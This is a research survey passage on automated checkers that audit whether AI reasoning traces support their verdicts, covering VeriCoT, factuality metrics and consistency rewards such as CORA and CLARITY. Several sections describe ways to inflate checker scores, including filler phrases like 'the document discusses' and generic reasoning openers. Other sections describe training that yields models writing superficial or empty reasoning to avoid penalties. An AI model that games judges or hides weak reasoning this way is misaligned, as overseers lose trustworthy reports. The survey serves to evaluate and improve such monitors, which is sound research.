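On the rule puzzles, passing VeriCoT's check is clearly informative about whether the answer is correct. On the biomedical questions it is barely informative, since only about 86 traces passed and a four-point difference could easily be chance. These columns measure only whether answers were correct. Nobody labelled whether the steps followed, so the results don't show how many unsupported verdicts VeriCoT catches or how many good traces it rejects.

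VeriCoT rejects between 55% and 85% of traces, most often because they contain ungrounded steps. When the researchers returned the errors to the model and asked it to revise its reasoning, contradictions and ungrounded steps became less frequent, but translation failures stayed at about the same rate. A stronger model would probably make fewer syntax errors, but some sentences have no equivalent in the form of logic that VeriCoT uses. One tax-law trace failed because it included the remark "there might be jurisdictional implications", which states a possibility instead of a fact. Reasoning models often hedge, so many of their traces would have this problem.

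Other systems combine the two approaches. *Neuro-Symbolic Logical Reasoning with Textual Entailment* (Sadeddine and Suchanek, 2026) pairs a logical reasoner with an entailment model that handles differences in phrasing. For questions about a given text, *NSF-CoT* (Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues) formally checks each step of a trace against the evidence.

### Which errors remain

The table below shows the results that three of these methods should give on the earlier tender traces if every component works as intended. Each trace has the verdict added as a final statement. ARES takes the trace's statements about the bid as base claims, while VeriCoT has both the tender and the bid as source documents.

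| Trace | Verdict | Consecutive sentences | ARES | VeriCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks; price under the cap; "the bid meets the requirements" | Compliant | Passes | Flags | Flags |
| Misreads the bid as four weeks; price under the cap | Compliant | Passes | Passes | Flags |
| Six weeks exceeds 30 days; "so the bid is compliant" | Non-compliant | Flags | Passes the verdict, flags the slip | Flags |
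| The bidder's office is abroad, which the tender allows | Non-compliant | Passes | Flags | May pass |

VeriCoT flags the misread bid because it can't find "four weeks" in the source documents. The flag is useful to someone who wants correct verdicts, but the trace does support its verdict. ARES handles the slip in the third trace well. It drops the sentence that doesn't follow and finds that the rest justify "non-compliant", and the low score for that sentence shows the auditor where the trace went wrong.

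The example of the office abroad is the hardest for VeriCoT. The stated reason doesn't justify the verdict, so VeriCoT looks for premises that would, and it can find them in the bid and the tender even though the trace never mentions them. Withholding the bid prevents this, as it does with the NLI checkers. A language model might still propose a rule against foreign bidders as common sense, and VeriCoT would reject that rule only if it had already translated the tender's permission into logic.

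VeriCoT lists every premise it adds, so a person can look for ones like this. It can also use a language model to judge them. The model rated 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable, but only 77% to 81% necessary for the step they were meant to support. An unnecessary premise may be harmless, or it may provide support that should have come from the trace's own reasons.

Strictness can also make a checker reject a trace whose conclusion follows. In one rule puzzle, a trace argues correctly from "the mouse eats the tiger" to the right answer, but also remarks that no other animal eats anything. That remark is false, since the rabbit eats the dog, and VeriCoT fails the trace even though the conclusion doesn't depend on the remark. The flag would be useful in an audit for sloppy reasoning, but it is a false positive if the goal is to find unsupported verdicts.

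Mistakes in translating text into formulas are harder to spot because the solver's answer looks like a proof. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT proves things only about the formulas, which may not match the text. Their main example shows how easily the two can differ. Charlie was born in 2005, and a premise limits a person's age to at most the current year minus the birth year. According to the paper, a trace claiming that Charlie is "at most 15" in 2023 would contradict this premise. But the formula only makes him at most 18, which is compatible with being at most 15, so the solver would report the claim as ungrounded, not as a contradiction. VeriCoT would still fail the trace, but it would give the auditor the wrong reason.

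## How much do scores depend on wording?

"The bid misses the deadline" and "The bid does not meet the deadline" give the same reason, so a checker that measures support should treat them alike. VeriCoT's solver takes only formulas as input, so rewording a trace affects the solver's result only if it changes the formulas the trace is translated into. Most other checkers score the text itself. If their scores depend on phrasing, an audit may flag a verdict because of how the model writes.

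*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested six summary checkers for this weakness. They were QuestEval, SummaC's learned variant, AlignScore, MiniCheck, UniEval (a T5 model that answers yes/no questions about a summary), and GPT-4o-mini prompted to score how consistent a summary is with its source.

### Easy and hard summaries

Ramprasad and Wallace first trained a small neural network to predict human labels from surface features alone. The features included how many word pairs and names a summary shares with its source, how many of its words are new, and how much shorter it is. They called a summary easy if the network labelled it correctly and confidently, and hard if the network was confident but wrong. They called the fifth of summaries with the least confident predictions medium.

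All six checkers had their highest AUC on the easy summaries and a much lower AUC on the hard ones. AUC dropped the most for QuestEval and SummaC. UniEval, MiniCheck and the prompted model did better on the medium summaries but also did poorly on the hard ones.

This suggests that the checkers partly rely on the same surface features as the network, but labelling errors may exaggerate the effect. A mislabelled summary whose surface features point to the correct label ends up in the hard group, and even a perfect checker would be marked wrong on it. Seo and colleagues found such labelling errors in similar benchmarks.

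### Corrections and harmless edits

Ramprasad and Wallace tested this more directly with two kinds of edits. The first were corrections to summaries that people had marked as inconsistent and then fixed with as few changes as possible. The second were rewrites by a language model, which changed summaries in eight ways that should leave the facts unchanged, such as paraphrasing, shuffling sentences or adding an irrelevant sentence from the source. A good checker's score should rise after a correction and stay about the same after a harmless edit.

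Correcting a summary did not meaningfully raise its score with QuestEval or SummaC. Adding a source sentence to a faulty summary raised its score substantially with every checker except QuestEval and the prompted model, often as much as a real correction did. This can happen with SummaC because it averages sentence scores. The invented summary about electric buses scored 0.6, the average of its two sentences. Adding a copied sentence that scores 0.98 raises the average to 0.73, although the false claim about every route is still there. The increase makes some sense because a larger share of the summary is now supported, but it could put a bad summary above a cut-off of 0.7.

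MiniCheck and UniEval often gave summaries lower scores when the rewrite added negation. For example, one rewrite changed a statement that the author "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day to a statement that the author "did not realize" it was not on the day they thought. Only the prompted model both consistently scored the corrected summaries higher and kept its scores fairly steady under the other edits.

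### Phrases that raise a score

Ramprasad and Wallace then looked for text that raises scores without saying anything. They searched the highest-scoring fifth of summaries for characteristic word pairs and found phrases such as "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence that simply asserts consistency. These are some of the most striking results:

| Checker | Claim | Added text | Score before | Score after |
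|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, learned layer | 147 people are in critical condition | "The summary entails the information the document discusses" | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| AlignScore | The PlayStation 4 reached the UK on November 29, 2013 | The same sentence | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| UniEval | Byte Pair Encoding helps with confidentiality | "The claim is consistent with the information the document discusses" | 0.48 | 0.74 |
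| MiniCheck | Water has "structural memory" | "The document discusses" | 0.005 | 0.49 |

The average effects were smaller. Adding a phrase to a summary raised these four checkers' scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the facts. A phrase on its own scored over 0.2 higher than the real summary it replaced. These gains were often larger than the difference in scores between summaries from small models and those from much larger ones. The prompted model's scores hardly changed.

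Harmless text can also affect training. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that supported but irrelevant claims raised a factuality reward.

### When the source contradicts what the model knows

The prompted model has a different weakness. Its scores may depend on what it learned in training rather than on the document. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with Wikipedia claims and altered versions of them, each paired with a document that supports it. GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported summary above the supported one in 0.2% of cases when the document was factual, and in 3.1% when the document was counterfactual and the unsupported summary was therefore the true one. The second rate is still low, but it matters for auditing because a trace with a false premise resembles a counterfactual document.

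Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects with a harsher test in *Judging Against the Reference*. They asked models to grade answers against a reference answer, which they sometimes replaced with a wrong one. On science questions with random replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because it rejected answers that matched the altered reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Reasoning before answering also helped. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to 49.3% when it answered directly and to 85.2% when it reasoned first.

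The size of the effect also depends on which judge measures it. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had judges score sentences that models had written from lists of facts, some true and some altered. On a five-point scale, Kimi K3 scored the sentences from altered facts 0.05 points lower than those from true facts, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored them 0.18 points lower. Kimi agreed better with human annotators, but it still scored sentences from true facts more generously than the annotators did.

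### Longer documents

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, repeated the harmless edits on human-written summaries of science fiction stories, human rights judgments and computer science papers. They tested both versions of SummaC, AlignScore, UniEval, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, and BARTScore, which measures how probable a language model finds the summary given the source. GPT-4o made seven kinds of edit. The effects were largest on the 351 legal summaries, and the table shows the average scores for four of the edits:

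| Checker | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Source sentence added | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| SummaC, maximum and average | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| SummaC, learned layer | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

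Paraphrasing barely changed MiniCheck and UniEval scores, but negation cut them by more than half. The negated sentences were supposed to be logically equivalent to the originals, with "expensive" becoming "not inexpensive", for example. However, an NLI model labelled between 54% and 68% of them as contradicting the original summary, compared with about 5% or less for the other edits. Mujahid and colleagues argue that this mostly shows that GPT-4o added negation as intended. But in their own example, a sentence saying that certain neural networks learn from observations became one saying that they don't. Some of the low scores were therefore correct, though nobody knows how many, because the NLI model may also mislabel negated sentences as contradictions. The drops for AlignScore and SummaC after paraphrasing are better evidence of a wording problem, since the NLI model labelled fewer than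 1% of the paraphrased legal sentences as contradictions.

Scores also depend on how much source text the checker receives. For long documents, Mujahid and colleagues gave the checker the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence, along with their neighbours. When they included two neighbours on each side instead of none, AlignScore's average on the legal summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.64 and MiniCheck's from 0.47 to 0.60. The simple version of SummaC rose only from 0.36 to 0.39.

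They also measured how similar each summary sentence was to the source as a whole. A general statement that condenses many passages is similar to much of the document, while a specific detail is similar to only a few sentences. On the legal and fiction summaries, scores fell as similarity rose, especially for AlignScore and BARTScore. On the computer science papers, many scores rose instead, perhaps because several papers repeated the same claim. No one labelled the sentences as supported or unsupported, so these results don't show how often the checkers are wrong.

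### Where the shortcuts came from

Researchers found similar weaknesses in NLI models years earlier and traced them to the training data. To build the standard datasets, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one sentence it entails, one it contradicts and one that is neutral. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the written sentences without the premises. It chose the right label 67% of the time on one dataset and about 53% on another, compared with about 35% for always giving the most common label.

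The workers' wording gave clues to the correct label. They often wrote contradictions by adding words such as "no" or "never", and neutral sentences by adding a purpose or cause, so "because" became a sign of neutrality. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that only 1,521 of 206,175 training examples in one version of MultiNLI were entailments containing a negation word. Such data does little to teach a model that a premise can entail a negative statement.

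McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether models predict entailment from word overlap. In MultiNLI, they found 2,158 examples in which every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise and the label was entailment, but only 261 with the same overlap and a different label. They then wrote test sentences for which predicting entailment from overlap gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't entail "The doctor paid the actor". All four models they tested did well on MultiNLI, but most of their scores on the misleading cases were below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding similar sentences to the training data reduced the problem.

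These models are now obsolete, and later training sets such as Adversarial NLI target their shortcuts. But the newer checkers' trouble with negation looks much like the old pattern.

### What probably carries over to reasoning traces

Neither Ramprasad and Wallace nor Mujahid and colleagues tested whether a reasoning trace supports its verdict, so what follows is inference. Traces differ from news articles in several ways that should make scores depend more on wording.

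Traces repeat the possible answers, so one that considers both "compliant" and "non-compliant" will contain most of the words in both verdicts. A checker that relies on word overlap will tend to score both highly. Conditional sentences are a particular risk because they can contain nearly the whole verdict without asserting it, as in "If the covering letter were binding, the bid would meet the requirements." The best of McCoy and colleagues' models recognized only 49% of the time that a premise does not entail a clause following "if". Current models should do better, but they could still mistake the abandoned hypotheses discussed earlier for conclusions.

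Negation could bias an audit against one kind of verdict. Suppose the auditor's statement for "non-compliant" is "The bid does not meet the requirements". If the checker gives negative statements lower scores, it will flag rejected bids more often than accepted ones, even when the reasoning is equally good. The inconsistency rate would then rise whenever the model rejected more bids. The auditor can easily test for this by also scoring "The bid misses at least one requirement" and seeing whether the result changes, but can't control negation inside the trace in the same way.

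The effect of stock phrases is harder to predict. Ramprasad and Wallace added filler to the hypothesis, but in a trace audit, words like "therefore" are usually in the premise. However, methods that score each step treat the steps as hypotheses, so empty steps could raise the average score. The auditor may also add filler to the hypothesis by accident. CORA's hypothesis begins with "The final answer is:", which gives as little information about the evidence as "the document discusses". If the phrase raises every score, comparing the verdict's score with those of the other possible answers, each introduced by the same phrase, should cancel much of the effect.

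A verdict is also the kind of general statement that some checkers handled poorly in long legal texts. "The bid meets the requirements" sums up everything in a trace about price, delivery and quality. Searching the trace for the most similar sentences would often return only a restatement of the verdict.

### Tests on reasoning so far

Several studies from 2026 have edited reasoning directly, though mostly to test other kinds of checker. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, tested five process reward models, which score each step of a solution, on 4,687 solutions to mathematics problems. They added redundant steps, reordered steps where the logic allowed it, or inserted words such as "clearly". The correlation between Math-Shepherd's scores and correct answers was 0.381 on the original solutions. Redundant steps lowered it by 0.128 and reordering by 0.152, but confident wording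 by only 0.011. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scored nearly half of the solutions more than 10% higher when redundant steps were added. For a small prompted model, the correlation fell by at most 0.014 under any edit.

Where a checker averages its step scores, the effect of extra steps follows from simple arithmetic. If a trace has k steps with an average score of b, adding m steps with an average of a changes the result by

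m / (k + m) × (a − b)

so repetition helps whenever the repeated steps score above the existing average. The copied sentence in the bus summary raised SummaC's score in the same way.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found much less sensitivity to style. Rephrasing a solution or changing its verbosity moved the scores of two process reward models by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. One of them was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which Shihab and colleagues had found sensitive to redundant steps. The results may differ because Tiwari and colleagues took Qwen's lowest step score as the score for the whole solution, and extra good steps alone can't raise that. But stable scores aren't enough to make a metric reliable, since Qwen's scores also mostly stayed high when solutions were paired with unrelated questions.

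Results for prompted judges are similarly mixed. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) asked models to find a planted error in the records of an agent playing a text game. Rewording the faulty step changed GPT-4.1's accuracy by 1.4 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.4, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. However, both models found fewer than 60% of the errors in the original records. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), by contrast, found that a generic reasoning opener could make prompted judges accept a wrong answer.

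The study closest to a verdict audit is Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty (2026), *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*. They had five models write fact-checking traces for 8,600 political claims, damaged the traces to varying degrees, and measured how well different scores tracked the damage, using a rank correlation where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. ROSCOE's logical-inference score, ReCEval and a prompted judge each stayed at about 0.05 or below, while the researchers' own method reached 0.24 to 0.29. Some damage to a trace leaves the support for its verdict intact, so this is weaker evidence against support checkers than it first appears.

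### Pairs that would settle the question

None of these studies measured whether a checker responds more to lost support than to new wording. That would take *minimal pairs*, which are texts that differ in one detail. Suppose a trace says, "The tender's only requirements are delivery within 30 days and a price under the cap. The bid's price is under the cap, and it promises delivery in four weeks." A second version says "six weeks" instead. Each version then appears with both verdicts:

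| Delivery time in the trace | "Compliant" | "Non-compliant" |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | Supported | Unsupported |
| Six weeks | Unsupported | Supported |

Each trace and each verdict appears equally often with both labels, so a checker that looked at only the trace or only the verdict would be right half the time. This balance protects against the clues that Gururangan and colleagues found. It also protects against a more recent problem, that planted errors tend to have recognizable wording. In Xu and Gao's study, a simple word classifier that read each step in isolation found the planted error in all 311 game records.

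Each of the four combinations would also need harmless variants, such as a paraphrase, a repeated rule, an added "therefore", and verdicts worded with and without "not". *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) already combines edits that reverse the correct judgement with changes to format and phrasing, though not specifically for reasoning traces. The edits that remove support should vary too. *C2-Faith* (2026) replaced single steps in mathematical solutions with illogical ones and found that judges' accuracy ranged from 81% to 100% depending on the type of edit. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes how to make such edits by finding a sentence that the verdict depends on, removing or contradicting it, and checking that this introduced no other error.

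People would have to confirm the labels, because edits meant to be harmless can break an argument. Annotators who checked a sample of Shihab and colleagues' edited solutions rejected 11.3% of the reordered ones.

For each checker, the analysis would compare the average score gap between supported and unsupported versions with the average score change after a harmless edit. If the gap is 0.10 and filler alone can add 0.15, a higher score doesn't show whether an argument is better or just wordier. If a checker ranked the supported version higher in 80% of 400 independent pairs, the 95% interval would be about 76% to 84%.

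## What changes when a checker is trained on reasoning traces?

NLI models learn mostly from short pairs of sentences, and many of their failures on reasoning seem to come from gaps in that training. The obvious remedy is to train a checker on reasoning. Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at this in *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?*. They first tested existing models on samples from ten datasets, two of which pair a conclusion with a written rationale. A RoBERTa model trained on NLI data had a macro-F1 of 0.87 on science rationales from the Entailer project, but only 0.37 on ECQA, a set of explanations for answers to commonsense questions.

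GPT-4 and human annotators also scored low on ECQA, with a macro-F1 of only 0.48, because Sanyal and colleagues kept only the explanations of correct answers, so every label is "support". Once a checker rejects one explanation, its F1 for "not support" is zero and its macro-F1 can't exceed 0.5. A score of 0.48 therefore means that GPT-4 and the annotators accepted about 92% of the explanations. RoBERTa accepted about 59%, so it did reject too many good explanations, much as T5 rejected too many good inferences in REVEAL. Because ECQA has no explanations labeled "not support", it can't be used to test whether any of these checkers would catch a bad one.

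### Ranking one verdict above another

Sanyal and colleagues then trained Flan-T5, an instruction-following language model, on a mixture of NLI data, exam questions and rationales. Its score s(p, h) for a premise p and hypothesis h is the probability that it answers "Yes" rather than "No" when asked whether the hypothesis is correct given the premise. One version learned to label each pair. Another learned to rank two hypotheses for the same premise, using the loss

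loss = max(0, s(p, h′) − s(p, h) + m)

where h is the better-supported hypothesis, h′ is the weaker one and m is a margin. (The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, which contradicts its own description.) Suppose the premise is a trace that supports "non-compliant", and the model gives that verdict 0.6 and "compliant" 0.5. With a margin of 0.3 the loss is 0.2, and it reaches zero only when the scores are at least 0.3 apart.

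Ranking suits multiple-choice questions because a wrong option is often just less likely than the right one. For example, a camper who hears a scary ghost story will probably want to run away screaming, but might also want to cry. On a set of questions about everyday situations, the ranking version had a macro-F1 of 0.83 and the labelling version 0.66. Over all ten datasets, however, the ranking version averaged 0.78 and the labelling version 0.77. The average was 0.71 before training, and GPT-4 averaged 0.79.

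An auditor usually knows the possible verdicts, so ranking them is easy. But some verdict always ranks first, even if the trace contains no relevant reasons.

Sanyal and colleagues also used the ranking model as a filter. A language model wrote 40 traces for each question, Flan-T5 scored how well each trace supported its own answer, and a vote among the answers from the top five traces decided the final answer. Compared with a vote among all 40, this raised accuracy by between 6 and 7 points on average across four language models. The weaker models gained most, while ChatGPT improved by only 1.7 points, from 87.3% to 89.0%.

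Flan-T5 without the extra training already gave an average gain of about 4 points, and it accounted for 1.6 points of ChatGPT's 1.7-point gain. The trained version had an advantage on CommonsenseQA, one of the three test sets, because it was trained on ECQA, which consists of explanations for that set's questions. Higher accuracy is also only indirect evidence of better checking, since a filter that can answer the question itself can favour the right answer whatever the trace contains.

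### A classifier trained on 90,000 outputs

Cao and colleagues trained their checker, CORA's consistency model, on traces from models undergoing reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model writes several outputs for each question, and the ones with higher rewards become more likely. The researchers trained four Qwen vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on spatial questions, mathematics and visual puzzles. They collected about 719,000 outputs from the early, middle and late stages of training.

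GPT-5 labelled these outputs by extracting the trace's conclusion, extracting the final answer and comparing the two. The researchers selected about 90,000 premise-hypothesis pairs, used 80% to train ModernBERT, a small text classifier, and kept the rest for testing. Overall accuracy was 87.3%, but it varied by subject:

| Source of the outputs | Test pairs | Accuracy | Consistent pairs passed | Inconsistent pairs caught |
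|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 10,014 | 81.0% | 86.1% | 75.7% |
| Visual puzzles | 6,037 | 97.3% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Spatial questions | 2,036 | 89.2% | 91.1% | 87.4% |

Puzzles are probably easier because the traces are short and the answer is a colour, shape, size or number, so the checker may need to do little more than look for the answer in the trace. In mathematics, the checker missed about a quarter of the inconsistent outputs. About half of the test pairs are inconsistent, a far higher proportion than in most of the outputs the researchers measured, so a larger share of its flags would be wrong in practice.

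The test pairs come from the same models and tasks as the training pairs, so the results don't show how the classifier would do on other tasks, such as tender evaluations. Cao and colleagues also didn't test an off-the-shelf NLI model on the same pairs, so it's unclear how much of the 87% is due to training on traces.

The labels are a bigger limitation for an auditor. The paper defines consistency as the trace supporting or leading to the answer, but GPT-5 was instructed to check only whether the trace and answer point to the same value, which is conclusion match. The running example would count as consistent because its last sentence matches the verdict. Training on such labels rewards a classifier for finding the concluding sentence and ignoring the reasons before it.

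The labels are also the judgements of one model, GPT-5, with no reported human check. An output counted as inconsistent if GPT-5 could find no conclusion in the trace or no answer after it, so the labels don't separate incomplete outputs from contradictory ones.

### How often the verdict and the trace disagree

Cao and colleagues measured inconsistency on five benchmarks, again using GPT-5. In each table cell, the left percentage is the inconsistency rate after ordinary reinforcement learning, and the right is the rate when the reward included the classifier's score.

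| Model | CVBench (spatial) | MathVision | MathVista | PuzzleVQA | AlgoPuzzleVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 17.8 → 12.4 | 47.0 → 54.8 | 74.9 → 55.5 | 100 → 99.9 | 96.6 → 99.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.6 → 8.6 | 10.8 → 9.7 | 16.1 → 15.3 | 30.2 → 5.0 | 16.5 → 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 10.4 → 9.1 | 25.5 → 25.0 | 10.1 → 15.1 | 32.7 → 24.1 | 31.5 → 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.1 → 7.4 | 15.8 → 8.3 | 9.9 → 6.5 | 16.3 → 3.4 | 12.5 → 2.5 |

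The inconsistency rate fell in 17 of the 20 comparisons, most clearly for the larger models on puzzles. The smallest model's rate was 100%, probably because its traces were too empty to contain a conclusion and the labelling rule counted them as inconsistent. It can't mean that every trace argued against its answer.

An inconsistency rate is hard to interpret without knowing which outputs it covers, as the MathVision figures show. The table gives a rate of 15.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B after ordinary training, but a breakdown elsewhere in the paper puts 60.7% of its outputs in the inconsistent categories. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but its other figures suggest that the lower rate leaves out many outputs. If 84% of all outputs were consistent, and 27.2% of those were correct as reported, overall accuracy would be at least 23%, but the reported accuracy is 13.0%.

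These are small models from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current leading systems. *CLARITY* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that even GPT-4o was 97.9% consistent on legal and medical exam questions.

### Why rewarding correct answers isn't enough

In these experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer and a valid format, whatever the trace says. A common algorithm called GRPO compares each output with the others for the same question:

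advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes an output's trace and verdict more likely if the output's advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. Suppose the right verdict on a bid is "non-compliant", and a model writes four outputs. Two have traces that correctly argue for "non-compliant", and two have traces that misread the bid and argue for "compliant". In each pair, one output gives the verdict "non-compliant" and the other gives "compliant". The two outputs with the right verdict both get an advantage of +1, although one has a trace that argues against that verdict. The two with the wrong verdict both get −1, although one has a trace with sound reasoning.

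The reward therefore does not encourage the model to keep its verdict consistent with its trace. If the model can guess answers from cues such as the order of the options, the trace may stop affecting the verdict. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that when one model answered video questions, sound reasoning led to a wrong answer in 18.4% of cases and flawed reasoning led to a right one in 2.5%. In contrast, Cao and colleagues found that when the trace's conclusion and the final answer disagreed, the final answer was more often correct.

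Several groups have found that inconsistency grows during training. Lin and colleagues trained a model on judicial exam questions and saw inconsistency rise from 7% to 31% while accuracy improved. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) found that a vision-language model's accuracy rose from 51% to 54% over a training run, while its inconsistency rate rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. The rate excludes outputs without a valid answer, so they can't explain the increase.

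### Four ways to reward consistency

CORA adds the classifier's score to the training signal. It calculates one advantage for correctness and format and another for consistency, then sums them. In mathematics and puzzles, the consistency advantage gets half weight.

CLARITY uses a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as its checker, with no further training. The checker reads the question and the trace, then names the options endorsed in the trace. The output loses a point if these differ from the chosen options or if the trace contains no clear judgements. To make the traces easier to read, a short first stage of training rewards the model that writes them for discussing one option at a time.

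Huang and colleagues' method, ACRE, needs no separate checker. It shuffles the answer options and has the model answer again from the same trace. The output gets a bonus of 1 if both answers are the same and correct, 0.9 if they differ and one is correct, and 0.3 if they are the same and wrong.

*SAIL-RL* (Shu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini to give three yes/no scores, for sound logic, factual accuracy, and whether the answer follows from the trace. For the last score, Gemini is told to ignore whether the reasoning is true, so "the sun is blue" passes if the trace's premises are that the sun is cold and cold things are blue. Gemini also checks for gaps and new information, so this score is closer to a test of support than CORA's labels are. SAIL-RL averages the three scores and multiplies the result by the correctness of the answer. Another factor scores whether the model was right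 to reason at length or answer directly.

The table applies these rules to the four tender outputs. It leaves out rewards for format and length. Its entries depend on four assumptions: every checker works perfectly, ACRE's second answer follows the trace, SAIL-RL's judge treats misreading the bid as a factual error but not a logical one, and writing out the reasoning was appropriate.

| Trace argues for | Verdict | Correct answers only | CORA | CLARITY | ACRE | SAIL-RL |
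|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compliant (sound) | Non-compliant | +1.0 | +1.5 | +1.4 | +1.0 | +1.6 |
| Compliant (misreads the bid) | Non-compliant | +1.0 | +0.5 | 0.0 | +0.9 | 0.0 |
| Non-compliant (sound) | Compliant | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1.4 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Compliant (misreads the bid) | Compliant | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −1.4 | −0.8 |

All four methods rank the sound, consistent output highest. CORA and CLARITY discourage the sound trace with a wrong verdict more than the trace that misreads the bid and matches its wrong verdict. Only ACRE reverses that order, because it rewards a trace that leads to the correct answer on the second attempt. But ACRE barely penalizes a right verdict that contradicts its trace. When Huang and colleagues lowered the 0.9 bonus to 0.8 or 0.7, accuracy on one video benchmark fell by about two points.

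CLARITY raised average consistency on legal and medical questions from 75.3% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 91.8%, while accuracy went from 61.1% to 61.3%. The full method also recombines easy questions into harder ones. Without this step, consistency was 91.6% but accuracy was only 59.3%. The model had been 90.5% consistent before any reinforcement learning, so CLARITY mostly prevented the drop in consistency seen with ordinary reinforcement learning.

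ACRE did slightly better than that on MathVista, where consistency was 85.2% before reinforcement learning, 81.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 87.5% with ACRE. Figures were much lower on its own shuffling test, where ACRE's two answers agreed only 17.3% of the time on one video benchmark. Huang and colleagues point out that traces often end with phrases like "thus the answer is (C)". After shuffling, C is a different option, so a model that copies the letter fails even if the reasoning was sound. Some of the improvement on this test may therefore come from traces naming the option instead of its letter.

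Shu and colleagues emphasize accuracy in their results for SAIL-RL. Including the three reasoning scores in the reward raised accuracy on MathVision from 47.3% to 49.4%. Multiplying the parts of the reward worked better than averaging them, which gave 46.1%, probably because a zero for bad reasoning cancels the credit for a correct answer.

### Optimizing against the checker

A checker that only audits finished outputs keeps making the same mistakes. If its score is used as a reward, training makes the model produce more of whatever the checker passes, including outputs it should have failed.

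Lin and colleagues found that training against a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen checker produced simpler and more superficial reasoning. With DeepSeek-V3's judgements as the standard, that checker caught 40% of inconsistent outputs, compared with 94% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 21% for the 0.5-billion-parameter version. Skipping CLARITY's first stage had a similar effect even with the 7-billion-parameter checker, with responses becoming much shorter and no longer going through the options. They suspect that the model was learning to leave out complicated reasoning that might be penalised. A checker made of fixed text patterns was worse still and cut answer accuracy by 11.4%.

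The way rewards are combined also matters. As an experiment, Cao and colleagues added the consistency and correctness rewards together before calculating a single advantage. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MathVista:

| Reward | Inconsistency rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness and format only | 9.9% | 67.9% |
| Consistency added to the same total | 0.5% | 68.1% |
| Separate advantages (CORA) | 6.5% | 69.3% |

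The gap between 68.1% and 69.3% could be due to chance in a single training run, but summing the rewards gave lower accuracy on all five benchmarks. Cao and colleagues attribute this to late training, when most outputs for a question are equally correct but their consistency scores still vary. Differences in the total reward, and therefore in the advantage, then come mainly from consistency. Computing separate advantages limits this effect. Giving consistency a smaller weight in the sum might do the same, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

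A trained checker also has to score outputs that increasingly differ from its training data. Jia and colleagues tested a reward model that scores each step of a trace. It helped early on and kept inconsistency from growing much, but the share of outputs that were both correct and consistent later fell, ending at 46.8% compared with 47.4% for ordinary training. They attribute this to the model producing outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. CORA's classifier was trained on outputs from every stage of ordinary training, which should help, but not on any from a model trained to score well on it.

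Jia and colleagues got their best results by having a language model rank all the correct outputs for a question side by side. This raised the share of correct and consistent outputs to 54.7%, compared with 52.3% when the same judge scored each output separately. The rewards from ranking also varied less when they repeated the judging. As in Sanyal and colleagues' work, comparing two candidates seems easier than giving one an absolute score.

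*VeriLogic* (2026) requires the model to submit a proof, which makes part of the reward harder to earn through plausible wording alone. This consistency reward depends on whether the model's reasoning, the result of checking the proof and the final decision agree, but the method doesn't verify every sentence of the written reasoning.

### Does lower inconsistency mean better reasoning?

A model can lower its inconsistency rate by reasoning better, but also by changing only its last sentence, changing a right answer to match a wrong trace, or writing so little that there is nothing to contradict. The published examples and results include most of these.

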